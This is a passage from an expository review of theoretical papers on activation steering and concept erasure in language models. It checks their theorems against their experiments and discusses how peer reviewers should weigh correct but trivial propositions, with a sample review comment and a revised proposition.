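To test it, He and colleagues used 19,237 X-rays and measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. After erasure, a linear probe for chest tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the eraser's construction guarantees. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attacker still scored 0.771 on new data, down from 0.870 without erasure.

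The 0.771 overstates the support for the theorem, because the theorem concerns linear scores and the attacker could use a small neural network. Logistic regression, a linear method, scored 0.606, and some of that came from estimation error. Fitting the eraser on the released embeddings themselves removes this error, and logistic regression then scored 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. The predicted leakage exists but is small in this case.

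The same caution applies to their tests on photographs of faces, which covered 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After erasure, the average conditional score ranged from 0.860 to 0.900 across the models. But a neural network without access to the second attribute scored 0.863 to 0.903 on the unconditional measure. Almost all of this leakage therefore comes from erasure's familiar weakness against nonlinear predictors.

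The theory did better at predicting the loss in performance from erasure. On the X-rays, the linear score for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis kept it at 0.865 and leaked about as much (0.767). By also assuming that scores are normally distributed, He and colleagues derived a formula for the part of the loss that comes from comparing people with different values of the hidden attribute. The formula uses only measurements made before erasure, and it explained 92% to 96% of the variation across the 85 face pairs. For the X-rays it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual figure was 0.128.

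### Token probabilities that rise and then fall

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (by Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau) studies how a token's probability changes as steering gets stronger, using a highly simplified picture of language. Each concept is a set of tokens, with no token in more than one concept. For example, lower-case letters might be one concept and capitals another. A context contains tokens from only one concept, and each token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after any other. The language model is assumed to learn these probabilities perfectly, and its activation for each context is a list of freely adjustable numbers instead of the output of a transformer. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about concepts is unrealistic.

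Steering with the difference of means then multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. As with any change to the logits, a token gains probability only while its M exceeds the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. This average always rises with α, for the same reason as the average outcome in the robot theorem of Jeong and colleagues. A token's probability therefore grows until the average exceeds its M, then shrinks. Only the tokens with the largest M keep growing, and those with the smallest M shrink throughout. Tokens in the target concept have a positive M and the others do not, so the off-target tokens peak first.

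In this invented example, the target concept is joy:

| Steering strength | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "the" (M = 0) | "sad" (M = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 14% | 63% | 21% |
| 1 | 7% | 24% | 58% | 11% |
| 2 | 29% | 36% | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 62% | 28% | 9% | 0% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The word "the" peaks at a strength of about 0.45, and "happy" peaks at about 2.1. An engineer who kept increasing the strength to get more happy words would end up with one word repeated.

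The rise and fall in token probabilities doesn't depend on any of the assumptions about concepts or training. Adding any vector to the final activation, even a random one, changes each logit in proportion to α, and the softmax turns those changes into the rise and fall. The concept assumption matters for the order of the peaks, because it ensures that M is positive for target tokens and not for others. The paper notes that its main results hold whenever the signs separate in this way.

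The experiments used eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and twelve concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy. The paper tracks the eight tokens that were most likely at a steering strength of 200. With steering at middle and late layers, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising, as predicted. This is evidence that the pattern holds despite the nonlinear layers after the edit. It is weaker evidence about concepts, since a random vector should produce the same pattern. Because nearly all the tracked tokens were related to the target, the plots cannot show whether off-target tokens peak earlier.

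In a second theorem, the total probability of the target concept is an S-shaped function of ν(α), plus a constant. That formula alone has no content, since any curve between 0 and 1 fits it for some choice of ν. The informative part is the proof that ν always increases for the target concept. The appendix describes the predicted S-shape as "more often true than false" in generated text.

One exception was a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model steered towards evil, where the measured level of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted weakly related words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter prompt removed most of the early rise. This explanation is plausible but needs testing on new concepts, because the stricter prompt came after the prediction had failed.

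The theory also predicts that for small α the cross-entropy rises by about ½α² times the average variance of M. The formula has no term proportional to α because the theory assumes perfect training, and a model at the minimum of its loss can only get worse. A real model is not exactly at the minimum for every kind of text, so a small edit could sometimes help. The experiments confirmed the U shape but did not compare its width with the formula.

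The paper's result for very strong steering doesn't need the assumptions about concepts. Later layers normalise their input, which keeps their contributions bounded, so αv eventually dominates the residual stream. The final logits then approach those that v alone would produce, whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy should therefore level off, and it did in the experiments.

### Alignment and helpfulness

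Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, tried to bound the benefit and the cost of steering together. Their measure of alignment, B, is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. Their theorem has two premises:

- steering with strength r moves the final activation by a distance λr;
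- the logit of every aligned answer rises by at least Δ more than that of every misaligned answer, for each unit of that distance.

The odds of an aligned answer therefore grow by a factor of at least exp(Δλr). Since B is the hyperbolic tangent of half the log-odds,

B(r) ≥ tanh(½Δλr + artanh B₀),

where B₀ is the value without steering. The published theorem omits the ½, although the proof includes it. If B₀ = 0 and Δλr = 2, the proof gives a bound of 0.76 and the theorem 0.96. A model with one answer of each kind, whose logits move apart by just over 2, ends up at about 0.76, so the stronger bound is false.

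Even the correct version of the theorem is close to its second premise, that steering favours aligned answers, but it adds a rate that researchers can check. Wolf and colleagues used logits to estimate Δλ at 0.1 to 0.4, whereas fitting curves to Llama 2 13B's behaviour gave values of 0.5 to 3. A lower bound can still hold despite this mismatch, because behaviour may improve faster than the bound requires, though a bound this loose is not much use for prediction.

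The estimate from logits isn't a fair test of the premise either. The premise concerns the smallest gap between any aligned and any misaligned answer, but Wolf and colleagues measured the gap between averages. They also took the aligned and misaligned tokens from the model's top 40 with and without steering. This guarantees the result at the strength used to pick the tokens, even for a random vector. The steered top 40 has a total logit at least as high as the unsteered top 40 after steering, and its total before steering was no higher, so its average logit must have risen by at least as much.

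The second theorem is about helpfulness, defined as the probability P of a correct answer to an unrelated question. It assumes that steering changes the logits of the likely answers at random. The bound is

P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)A(1 + ½k²r²)),

where P₀ is the value without steering, k measures the size of the random changes and A is at most ½. With T likely answers, the bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, or half the time for a question with four options.

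An upper bound on helpfulness cannot rule out harm, so this bound does not support Wolf and colleagues' conclusion that weak steering leaves the model relatively unharmed. They base that conclusion on the bound being nearly flat around r = 0. The bound also cannot show that weak steering does harm, because A is at most ½, which keeps the bound above P₀ until kr exceeds √2. With the fitted values of k, between 0.33 and 0.66, that means a strength of at least 2.1 to 4.3, depending on k.

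A better argument for a quadratic decline in performance uses averages over many questions. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a two-choice question a probability of 90%. A random edit that shifts the log-odds up or down by 1 changes this to 96% or 77%, which average to 86%. On a single question, the change in probability is roughly proportional to the edit's strength. Across many questions, gains and losses partly cancel, leaving a smaller decline that is roughly quadratic in the strength.

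The measurements agree with this picture, and they support the trade-off better than the theorems do. On multiple-choice questions in law, genetics and computer science, the average probability of a correct answer fell slowly at first and then faster. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn B from negative to positive for every behaviour tested, with a moderate loss of helpfulness. The values of k estimated directly from logits, 0.1 to 0.4, were also roughly the right size.

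Wolf and colleagues also claim that a large enough edit can overcome any adversarial prompt. This requires the final activation to keep moving in proportion to the edit's size r, but they found that it does so only for small r. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that normalisation makes the logits level off, so the probability of an aligned answer need not approach 1.

### Trading examples for steering

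Instead of steering a model towards a persona, one can put examples of that persona's answers in the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that the two methods add up. If the prompt contains N examples and the steering strength is m, their equation is

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + am + γNˢ.

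Here b is the model's initial tendency, a and γ are the effects of steering and of examples, and s is below 1 because later examples count for less. The persona's answer becomes the likelier one when the log-odds reach zero, at

N* = (−(b + am)/γ)^(1/s).

For instance, with b = −4, a = γ = 1 and s = ½, the model needs (4 − m)² examples to switch. That is 16 examples without steering, 9 at a steering strength of m = 1, and 4 at m = 2.

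The linear effect of steering follows directly from the assumption that log-odds are linear in the activation, whatever angle the steering vector makes with other directions. The derivation also assumes that concept directions are nearly orthogonal, but the equation holds without this assumption.

The additivity could easily have been false. Steering might have had less effect after 50 examples than after 5, or the reverse. Bigelow and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, using up to 128 examples and 1,000 yes-or-no questions per persona. They fitted the equation's four parameters on some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at the others. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover point N*.

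Correlations this high are impressive for so few parameters. They are somewhat less impressive because the curves are smooth and all rise from near 0 to near 1, and the omitted strengths often fall between fitted ones. A tougher test would add a term for interaction between m and N and see whether the predictions improve. Bigelow and colleagues also interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief and examples as evidence. The equation fits equally well if steering counts as a fixed amount of extra evidence, so we cannot tell from the experiment which description is right.

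The equation describes averages over many prompts and applies only to moderate steering strengths, up to 3 in either direction for some personas and 1.5 for others. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Within those limits, the result is useful for safety because it implies that a model that seems stable under a given edit may switch abruptly once a conversation gets longer.

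### Whether a steering vector is unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour cannot single out one steering vector as the true direction of a concept. Let J be the Jacobian that gives the effect of a small change in an activation on the logits. If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, it is in the null space of J, and

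J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv.

To a first approximation, v and v + n therefore have the same effect at every strength. The whole proof is an algebraic identity, and the result depends entirely on whether such an n exists.

The stated assumptions do not guarantee that the null space of J contains a nonzero direction. They require J to have a rank of at least 1 but allow it to have full rank, in which case its null space contains only zero. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has over 100,000 logits and 4,096 activation dimensions, so the shape of J does not force a larger null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the effective rank is often lower in large networks, but a low effective rank can come from directions whose effect is small rather than zero.

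The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, while the definition of equivalence covers all prompts. Suppose J is (1, 0) for one prompt and (0, 1) for another. Each has a one-dimensional null space, but the two null spaces share no nonzero vector. The theorem needs a null space that all prompts share, which is a much stronger assumption than each prompt having its own.

The experiments do not test for one. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random unit vectors orthogonal to v and checked whether scores for five traits changed in Llama 3.1 8B and a 3B Qwen model. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

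Being orthogonal to v is different from being in the null space of J. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of 1/64 with any given direction, so it should have little effect on a trait even if J has full rank. Raj's random control vectors, which were as long as the real ones, also had average effects close to zero. The added vectors may also have been short compared with v, since they had length 1 and Venkatesh and Kurapath define v as an unscaled difference of means. If v has length 10, adding a unit vector turns it by less than 6 degrees.

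In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average d was above 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model, and reached 0.291 for sentiment in Qwen. The vectors in those three combinations were therefore not equivalent by the paper's threshold.

Their comparison between extraction methods seems more promising, but the results may only reflect weak edits. The difference of means and the first principal component had cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the difference between their effects was below d = 0.27 in every case. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so unless some rule fixed it, several of these components should have pushed the trait the wrong way. Strong edits would then have produced a large d. Since none appeared, the results suggest that many of the edits did very little, and such edits would have similar effects even if their vectors were different.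 Braun and colleagues provide better evidence that different vectors can steer equally well, because they compared seven vectors by measuring the effect of steering itself.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from the covariance of activations. This finds directions along which activations rarely vary, but later layers may not ignore those directions. For example, AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' method, edits activations almost entirely along directions that harmless prompts rarely use, yet it dramatically changes the model's response to attacks. A direct test would compute J for many prompts, find the directions that least affect the output across all of them, and add long vectors along those directions. The theorem would gain real content if these vectors changed the output far less than random vectors of the same length.

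### Activations that no prompt produces

A similar question is whether a prompt could ever do what steering does. One argument that it cannot is that a prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the set of all prompts is countable, and so is the set of activations they produce. A countable set has zero volume in a continuous space, so a randomly chosen edit almost certainly produces an activation that no prompt can. The map from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective.

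The argument is correct, but it applies to any network, trained or not, and to any edit, however small. Adding random noise of one part in a billion would also take an activation outside the reachable set, so the conclusion applies to rounding errors as much as to harmful edits.

Countability also doesn't show how far a point is from the nearest activation a prompt can reach. The rational numbers are countable, yet every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. If prompt length is limited, prompts can reach only finitely many activations, and most points are some distance from all of them, but only measurement can show whether that distance is large.

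Even the claim about volume fails on a real computer, because activations have limited precision. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible activations made of 4,096 16-bit numbers. Counting alone therefore cannot prove that some activations are unreachable, though they might be if many prompts share the same activation.

To show that steering produces activations so unfamiliar that prompt-based safety tests no longer apply, researchers would need to measure how far those activations are from any that prompts produce. They would search for the prompt whose activation is closest to the steered one and compare the remaining gap with the usual distance between similar prompts. They would also compare the outputs, since different activations can lead to the same behaviour. For the personas that Bigelow and colleagues studied, adding enough examples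 to the prompt changed the average answers in much the same way as steering, even though almost certainly no prompt exactly reproduces the steered activations.

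## How much a proposition should count in peer review

The decomposition argument is correct but supports very few of the conclusions people might draw from it. A reviewer of a submission with such a result has to turn that verdict into scores and a recommendation. The venues give clear guidance on judging whether proofs are correct and whether claims go beyond them, but much less on how to treat a correct proof that adds nothing.

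### What the venues ask

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three main machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS requires every author to complete a checklist and rejects papers without one. Three of its items bear on steering theorems:

- The abstract and introduction should state the important assumptions, and their claims should match the results. Authors may mention goals they haven't reached if they make that clear.
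- Authors should point out strong assumptions, such as independence or an absence of noise, and discuss how robust the results are when those assumptions fail.
- Each theorem should state or refer to all its assumptions and have a complete, correct proof.

The decomposition argument satisfies the item on proofs, because it assumes only that v is nonzero. If the abstract then states that steering leaves other behaviour unchanged, the paper fails the item on claims. The item on proofs is more useful for other papers. For example, a reviewer could ask Jeong and colleagues to move the assumed form of the robot's policy from the definitions into the theorem, and ask Wolf and colleagues to add the missing ½.

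Answering "no" to a checklist question is usually not a reason for rejection at NeurIPS, which tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, uses almost the same wording as NeurIPS about strong assumptions.

ICML has reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately, each from 1 to 4. Soundness includes whether proofs are correct and rest on "reasonable assumptions", and a paper with modest contributions can still get full marks for it. A paper can be original by removing a restrictive assumption from earlier theory, so Miller and colleagues would earn credit for replacing exact orthogonality with a measure of overlap. ICML also tells reviewers to check whether the experiments test the paper's hypotheses, and a good benchmark score alone does not show that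 they do.

ICLR asks reviewers four questions, including whether the paper supports its claims. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) makes this its most important criterion. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, authors can close a gap between claims and evidence by adding evidence or reducing the claims. TMLR doesn't require novelty or significance, only that some of its readers would find the results interesting. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research*'s *reviewer guide* asks that papers with theoretical results also discuss how useful those results are in practice.

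The standard can also depend on how the authors classify their paper. NeurIPS (2026) introduced five contribution types, including "General", which it expects most authors to choose, and "Theory", for papers that mainly contribute analysis and proofs. A theory paper needs no experiments. NeurIPS tells reviewers to weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. But many steering papers take linearity for granted, so a reviewer who followed those norms could excuse the assumption that most needs testing.

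None of these venues defines a reasonable assumption or sets a penalty for a redundant theorem. NeurIPS comes closest to discussing triviality in its advice on negative results. Its example is that a linear classifier cannot separate classes with a nonlinear boundary. This result is rigorous and very important, but it isn't original because readers either know it or would not find it surprising. The same reasoning applies to the decomposition argument.

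Both NeurIPS and ICML give "a paper with well-known results" as an example of a strong reject. A paper with one familiar piece of algebra does not fit that description if it also reports new experiments.

### Mathematics that impresses

The best-known criticism of decorative theorems comes from Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They borrow the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer, who used it for writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them closely. Readers can then think a formal result supports an informal claim when it doesn't.

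"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" describes three forms of mathiness, and steering papers have examples of each. Some papers include a theorem that doesn't support their main claims, such as a proof about coordinates alongside a claim about behaviour. Others make claims that are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. Vu and Nguyen's statement that rotation "minimizes interference" sounds like a theorem, but they don't specify what quantity is minimized or which alternatives rotation is compared with. Others cite theorems of doubtful relevance, such as results about the last layer to support edits to the middle layers.

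Lipton and Steinhardt also warn against "suggestive definitions", which give a technical term a favourable everyday meaning. Bodin and colleagues call a direction "more effective" because it gives a shorter path to a boundary, and readers may assume it also changes behaviour more effectively.

Several of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples come from their own work. Steinhardt admits that a 2015 paper he wrote with Percy Liang discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little relevance to the algorithm but may have made the paper seem deeper. Lipton recalls an experienced postdoc telling him that a paper needed more equations. The postdoc was describing how reviewing works and didn't approve of it. Lipton and Steinhardt speculate that inexperienced reviewers are especially easy to fool with spurious theorems.

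Their most instructive example is the paper that introduced Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks. Its theorem covered convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, although the paper was mainly about non-convex ones. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but Adam still became one of the most widely used training algorithms. Reviewers would have been right to question the theorem, but rejecting the paper because of it would have been a mistake.

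Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested experimentally whether mathematics makes research look better. He paid 200 American adults 50 cents each to rate the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100. The participants, recruited online, all had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job prospects.

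Half the participants saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the second. The sentence introduced a mathematical model with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract. Eriksson then subtracted each participant's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the altered one.

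| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect was statistically significant but modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Reading more research did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

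Machine-learning reviewers most resemble the participants in the first row, who showed no sign of the bias. Eriksson reports a standard deviation of 19.2 for them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −5.9 to 3.3. A small bias is therefore possible, but one as large as in the humanities is unlikely. Eriksson cautions that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between fields. He also cites a 2008 study by Weisberg and others in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

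The experiment is weak evidence that expert reviewers overrate trivial theorems, because participants read abstracts instead of full papers and only 12% of them had a PhD. Unlike Eriksson's equation, the decomposition argument is correct and uses the right symbols. Mathematical training helps a reader spot a meaningless equation, but a reviewer who checks each line of a valid proof may never ask whether the conclusion matters.

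### What simple propositions are good for

Mathematics as simple as the decomposition argument can still be useful, for example in settling disputes. One application of the Pythagorean theorem refuted Dang and Ngo's claim that Vu and Nguyen's rotation changes an activation's length. Without a precise formula, the disagreement could have continued through many experiments.

Simple algebra can also expose problems in an experiment. Ogasawara and colleagues report two warmth scores with an unexplained gap between them, and a reader would only notice that the scores should match after writing down the identity that relates them.

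Definitions and common frameworks have value too. NeurIPS counts new abstractions as significant if they give researchers a vocabulary for studying something. Park and colleagues defined causally separable concepts, which made it possible to state what "other concepts" means in a guarantee. Im and Li made the differences between several steering methods easier to compare by putting the methods into one framework. And an engineer can use a property like PH = 0 in AlphaSteer to see what the code should do and how to check it.

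Defenders of simple results can also point out that many good theorems look obvious once proved. The length of a proof is a poor measure of a theorem's content, since the concept-erasure results from *LEACE* and from He and colleagues have short proofs, yet both go against what many people in the field would have expected.

A reviewer can guard against hindsight by writing down the premises and predicting the conclusion before reading the proof. If the prediction is wrong, or too vague to include the theorem's number or condition, the theorem probably has some content. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to cite references when they complain about a lack of novelty, which is another safeguard. For the decomposition argument, a reviewer could cite any linear algebra textbook. A reviewer who can neither cite an earlier version nor derive the result in a few lines should not call it trivial.

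These defences apply to the proposition itself. They don't justify inferring that behaviour is unchanged because a coordinate is unchanged, however useful that coordinate may be.

### Two model reviews

ICLR gives reviewers two examples of good reviews from earlier conferences. Both are about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but their arguments about theory also apply to steering papers.

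The first paper proposed Dual-AC, which trains a policy for choosing actions together with a function that estimates future reward. The reviewer leaned towards acceptance but questioned the theory. One theorem seemed to have appeared already in an earlier paper, which the reviewer named. The proof also seemed to rely on an unstated assumption that the function could represent the true future reward exactly. The reviewer pointed to where the appendix used this assumption and warned that it could be almost as restrictive as storing a separate value for every situation.

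This review is a good model for judging a steering theorem, because the reviewer identified the hidden premise, showed where it entered and explained how much it restricted the result. The reviewer also admitted they could not verify one step and offered to raise the score if the authors clarified these points. They treated the restrictive assumption as a reason to ask questions rather than an automatic reason to reject the paper.

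The second reviewer recommended rejection. The authors had said that their problem was most pressing for nonlinear systems, but they analysed only the linear case. Steering papers have the same gap when they prove a result about a linear readout and apply it to a whole network. The reviewer asked for "a proof or any kind of evidence" that the method was sound, so good experiments could have made up for the missing theory. But the experiments were also weak, with few runs and mostly insignificant differences. Together, the two weaknesses justified rejection much better than the linear analysis alone would have.

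### Weighing a proposition by its use

In most of these cases, a reviewer can weigh a proposition by the claims that rest on it. The same algebra can therefore deserve no comment in one paper and a serious objection in another.

| Use of the proposition | Example | What to request | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To describe the edit | Projection removes the component along v | At most, a clearer label | None |
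| To explain the results | Im and Li use the lowest loss L to explain which vector steers best | A test that the explanation could fail | Usually small, if the results stand without the explanation |
| To guarantee safety or unchanged behaviour | Sheng and colleagues' appendix promises no edit on "every benign activation" | A narrower claim, or measurements and an error term | Lower soundness until the authors correct it |
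| As the main contribution | A paper that offers little besides the decomposition argument | A conclusion that goes beyond the premises | Possible rejection for lack of content |

A proposition that is honestly labelled as a design property doesn't count against a paper, but adds little in its favour. Presenting the same property as a guarantee of safety or usefulness is an overclaim, and it matters more if someone might act on it. For instance, a company that believed a steering method could not affect harmless prompts might skip the tests that would reveal new refusals.

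A reviewer can keep the penalty for a trivial proposition in proportion by imagining the paper without it. If AlphaSteer had no proof that PH = 0, its benchmark results would be just as good, so the proof is no reason to reject the paper. Adding a redundant theorem shouldn't help a paper either, so a paper that would be too weak without one is still too weak. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest a similar check, asking whether one might have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job.

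Authors may keep adding redundant theorems under this rule, since the theorems carry no penalty and might occasionally impress someone. But these theorems take up space, and NeurIPS allows only nine pages of main text. A reviewer can also recommend moving the algebra to an appendix. A harsher rule would penalize authors for writing down properties that help readers check the method. It could also discourage unusual work, a risk that Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously. They present their standards as strong heuristics and write that a paper with one of these faults isn't necessarily bad.

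"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" also praises how the paper that introduced dropout presents an informal idea. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the paper speculates at length about a connection with sexual reproduction. That discussion is in a section labelled "Motivation", so readers can't mistake it for a result. Steering papers could likewise put the algebra behind their design properties under a heading such as "Properties of the edit".

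How an overclaim gets corrected depends on the venue. ICLR lets authors revise their papers during the discussion. NeurIPS does not, but it allows a detailed written response and lets authors make modest changes to the abstract after acceptance. A NeurIPS reviewer should therefore ask the authors to include the exact replacement wording in their response. If the authors refuse to narrow a central guarantee they can't support, rejection is reasonable, because the paper would still mislead readers.

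### A model review comment

Suppose a paper adds a vector v to a model's activations to reduce sycophancy. On new prompts, the share of sycophantic answers falls from 60% to 35%. The abstract adds that the method "provably preserves all other capabilities", and the proof is the decomposition argument. A reviewer might write:

> Proposition 1 is correct, but it does not support the abstract's claim that steering "provably preserves all other capabilities". The proof shows that adding αv leaves the part of the activation orthogonal to v unchanged, which is true of any nonzero vector, including a random one, and of an untrained model. To conclude that other capabilities stay the same, the paper would also need to show that later layers compute them from the orthogonal part alone. This is unlikely, because a larger component along v shrinks the rest of the activation when the next layer normalises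 it. I recommend presenting the result as a property of the edit and removing the quoted claim from the abstract. If the paper still makes a claim about other capabilities, I ask that it report how much they change at the strength used and compare this with random vectors of the same length. An error bound would be welcome but is not necessary. The reduction in sycophancy is a solid result that does not depend on Proposition 1, so the lack of a stronger theorem does not count against the paper. Narrowing the claim would raise the soundness score from 2 to 3.

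In this comment, the reviewer gives the authors an easy way to resolve the problem and tells them how their response would affect the score, as NeurIPS encourages. The reviewer also does not request a large experiment. ICLR asks reviewers to limit the scope of any new experiments they request, and NeurIPS reminds them that authors may not have much computing power.

Reviewers should be equally careful with their own evidence. For example, Venkatesh and Kurapath's result doesn't refute the proposition or the claim about other capabilities. They report in their abstract that orthogonal perturbations achieve "near-equivalent efficacy", but the vectors they added to v may have been too short to matter, so this doesn't show that directions orthogonal to v can steer the same behaviour.

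### The author's revision

The authors could replace Proposition 1 with the text below. Its error term is the Taylor bound for a smooth off-target measure, and all the figures are invented.

> Adding αv to an activation h, where v has length 1, changes the component of h along v by α and leaves the orthogonal component unchanged. This property is true by construction for every such v, and it does not imply that the model's other answers stay the same. To estimate the effect on those answers, let g(h) be the log-probability of the correct option on a multiple-choice question unrelated to sycophancy. If the curvature of g along the edit is at most M, then |g(h + αv) − g(h)| ≤ α|∇g(h)·v| + ½Mα². On 500 new questions with α = 4, the initial slope |∇g(h)·v| was at most 0.015 for 95% of questions, and the largest curvature at nine points along the edit was at most 0.01 for 95% of questions. Both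 limits therefore hold for at least 90% of questions, which gives an estimated bound of 0.14. The measured change was within 0.14 for 97% of questions. Accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.8%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 71.2%. The bound is not guaranteed, because the curvature could be higher between the measured points. These results cover one model, one layer and one strength, and they do not cover free-text answers.

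The bound is 4 × 0.015 + ½ × 0.01 × 16 = 0.14. A change of at most 0.14 in log-probability multiplies the probability of the correct answer by a factor between about 0.87 and 1.15. Readers can use this bound, unlike the original proposition, to decide whether the change is acceptable for their purpose.

The result doesn't automatically extend to stronger steering. If the same limits held at α = 8, the bound would be 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44, which would allow the probability of a correct answer to fall by more than a third. The authors would have to measure the curvature again over the longer path before relying on even that figure.

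Authors who don't want to make these measurements can instead answer the reviewer's objection by keeping only Property 1 and deleting the claim about other capabilities from the abstract.
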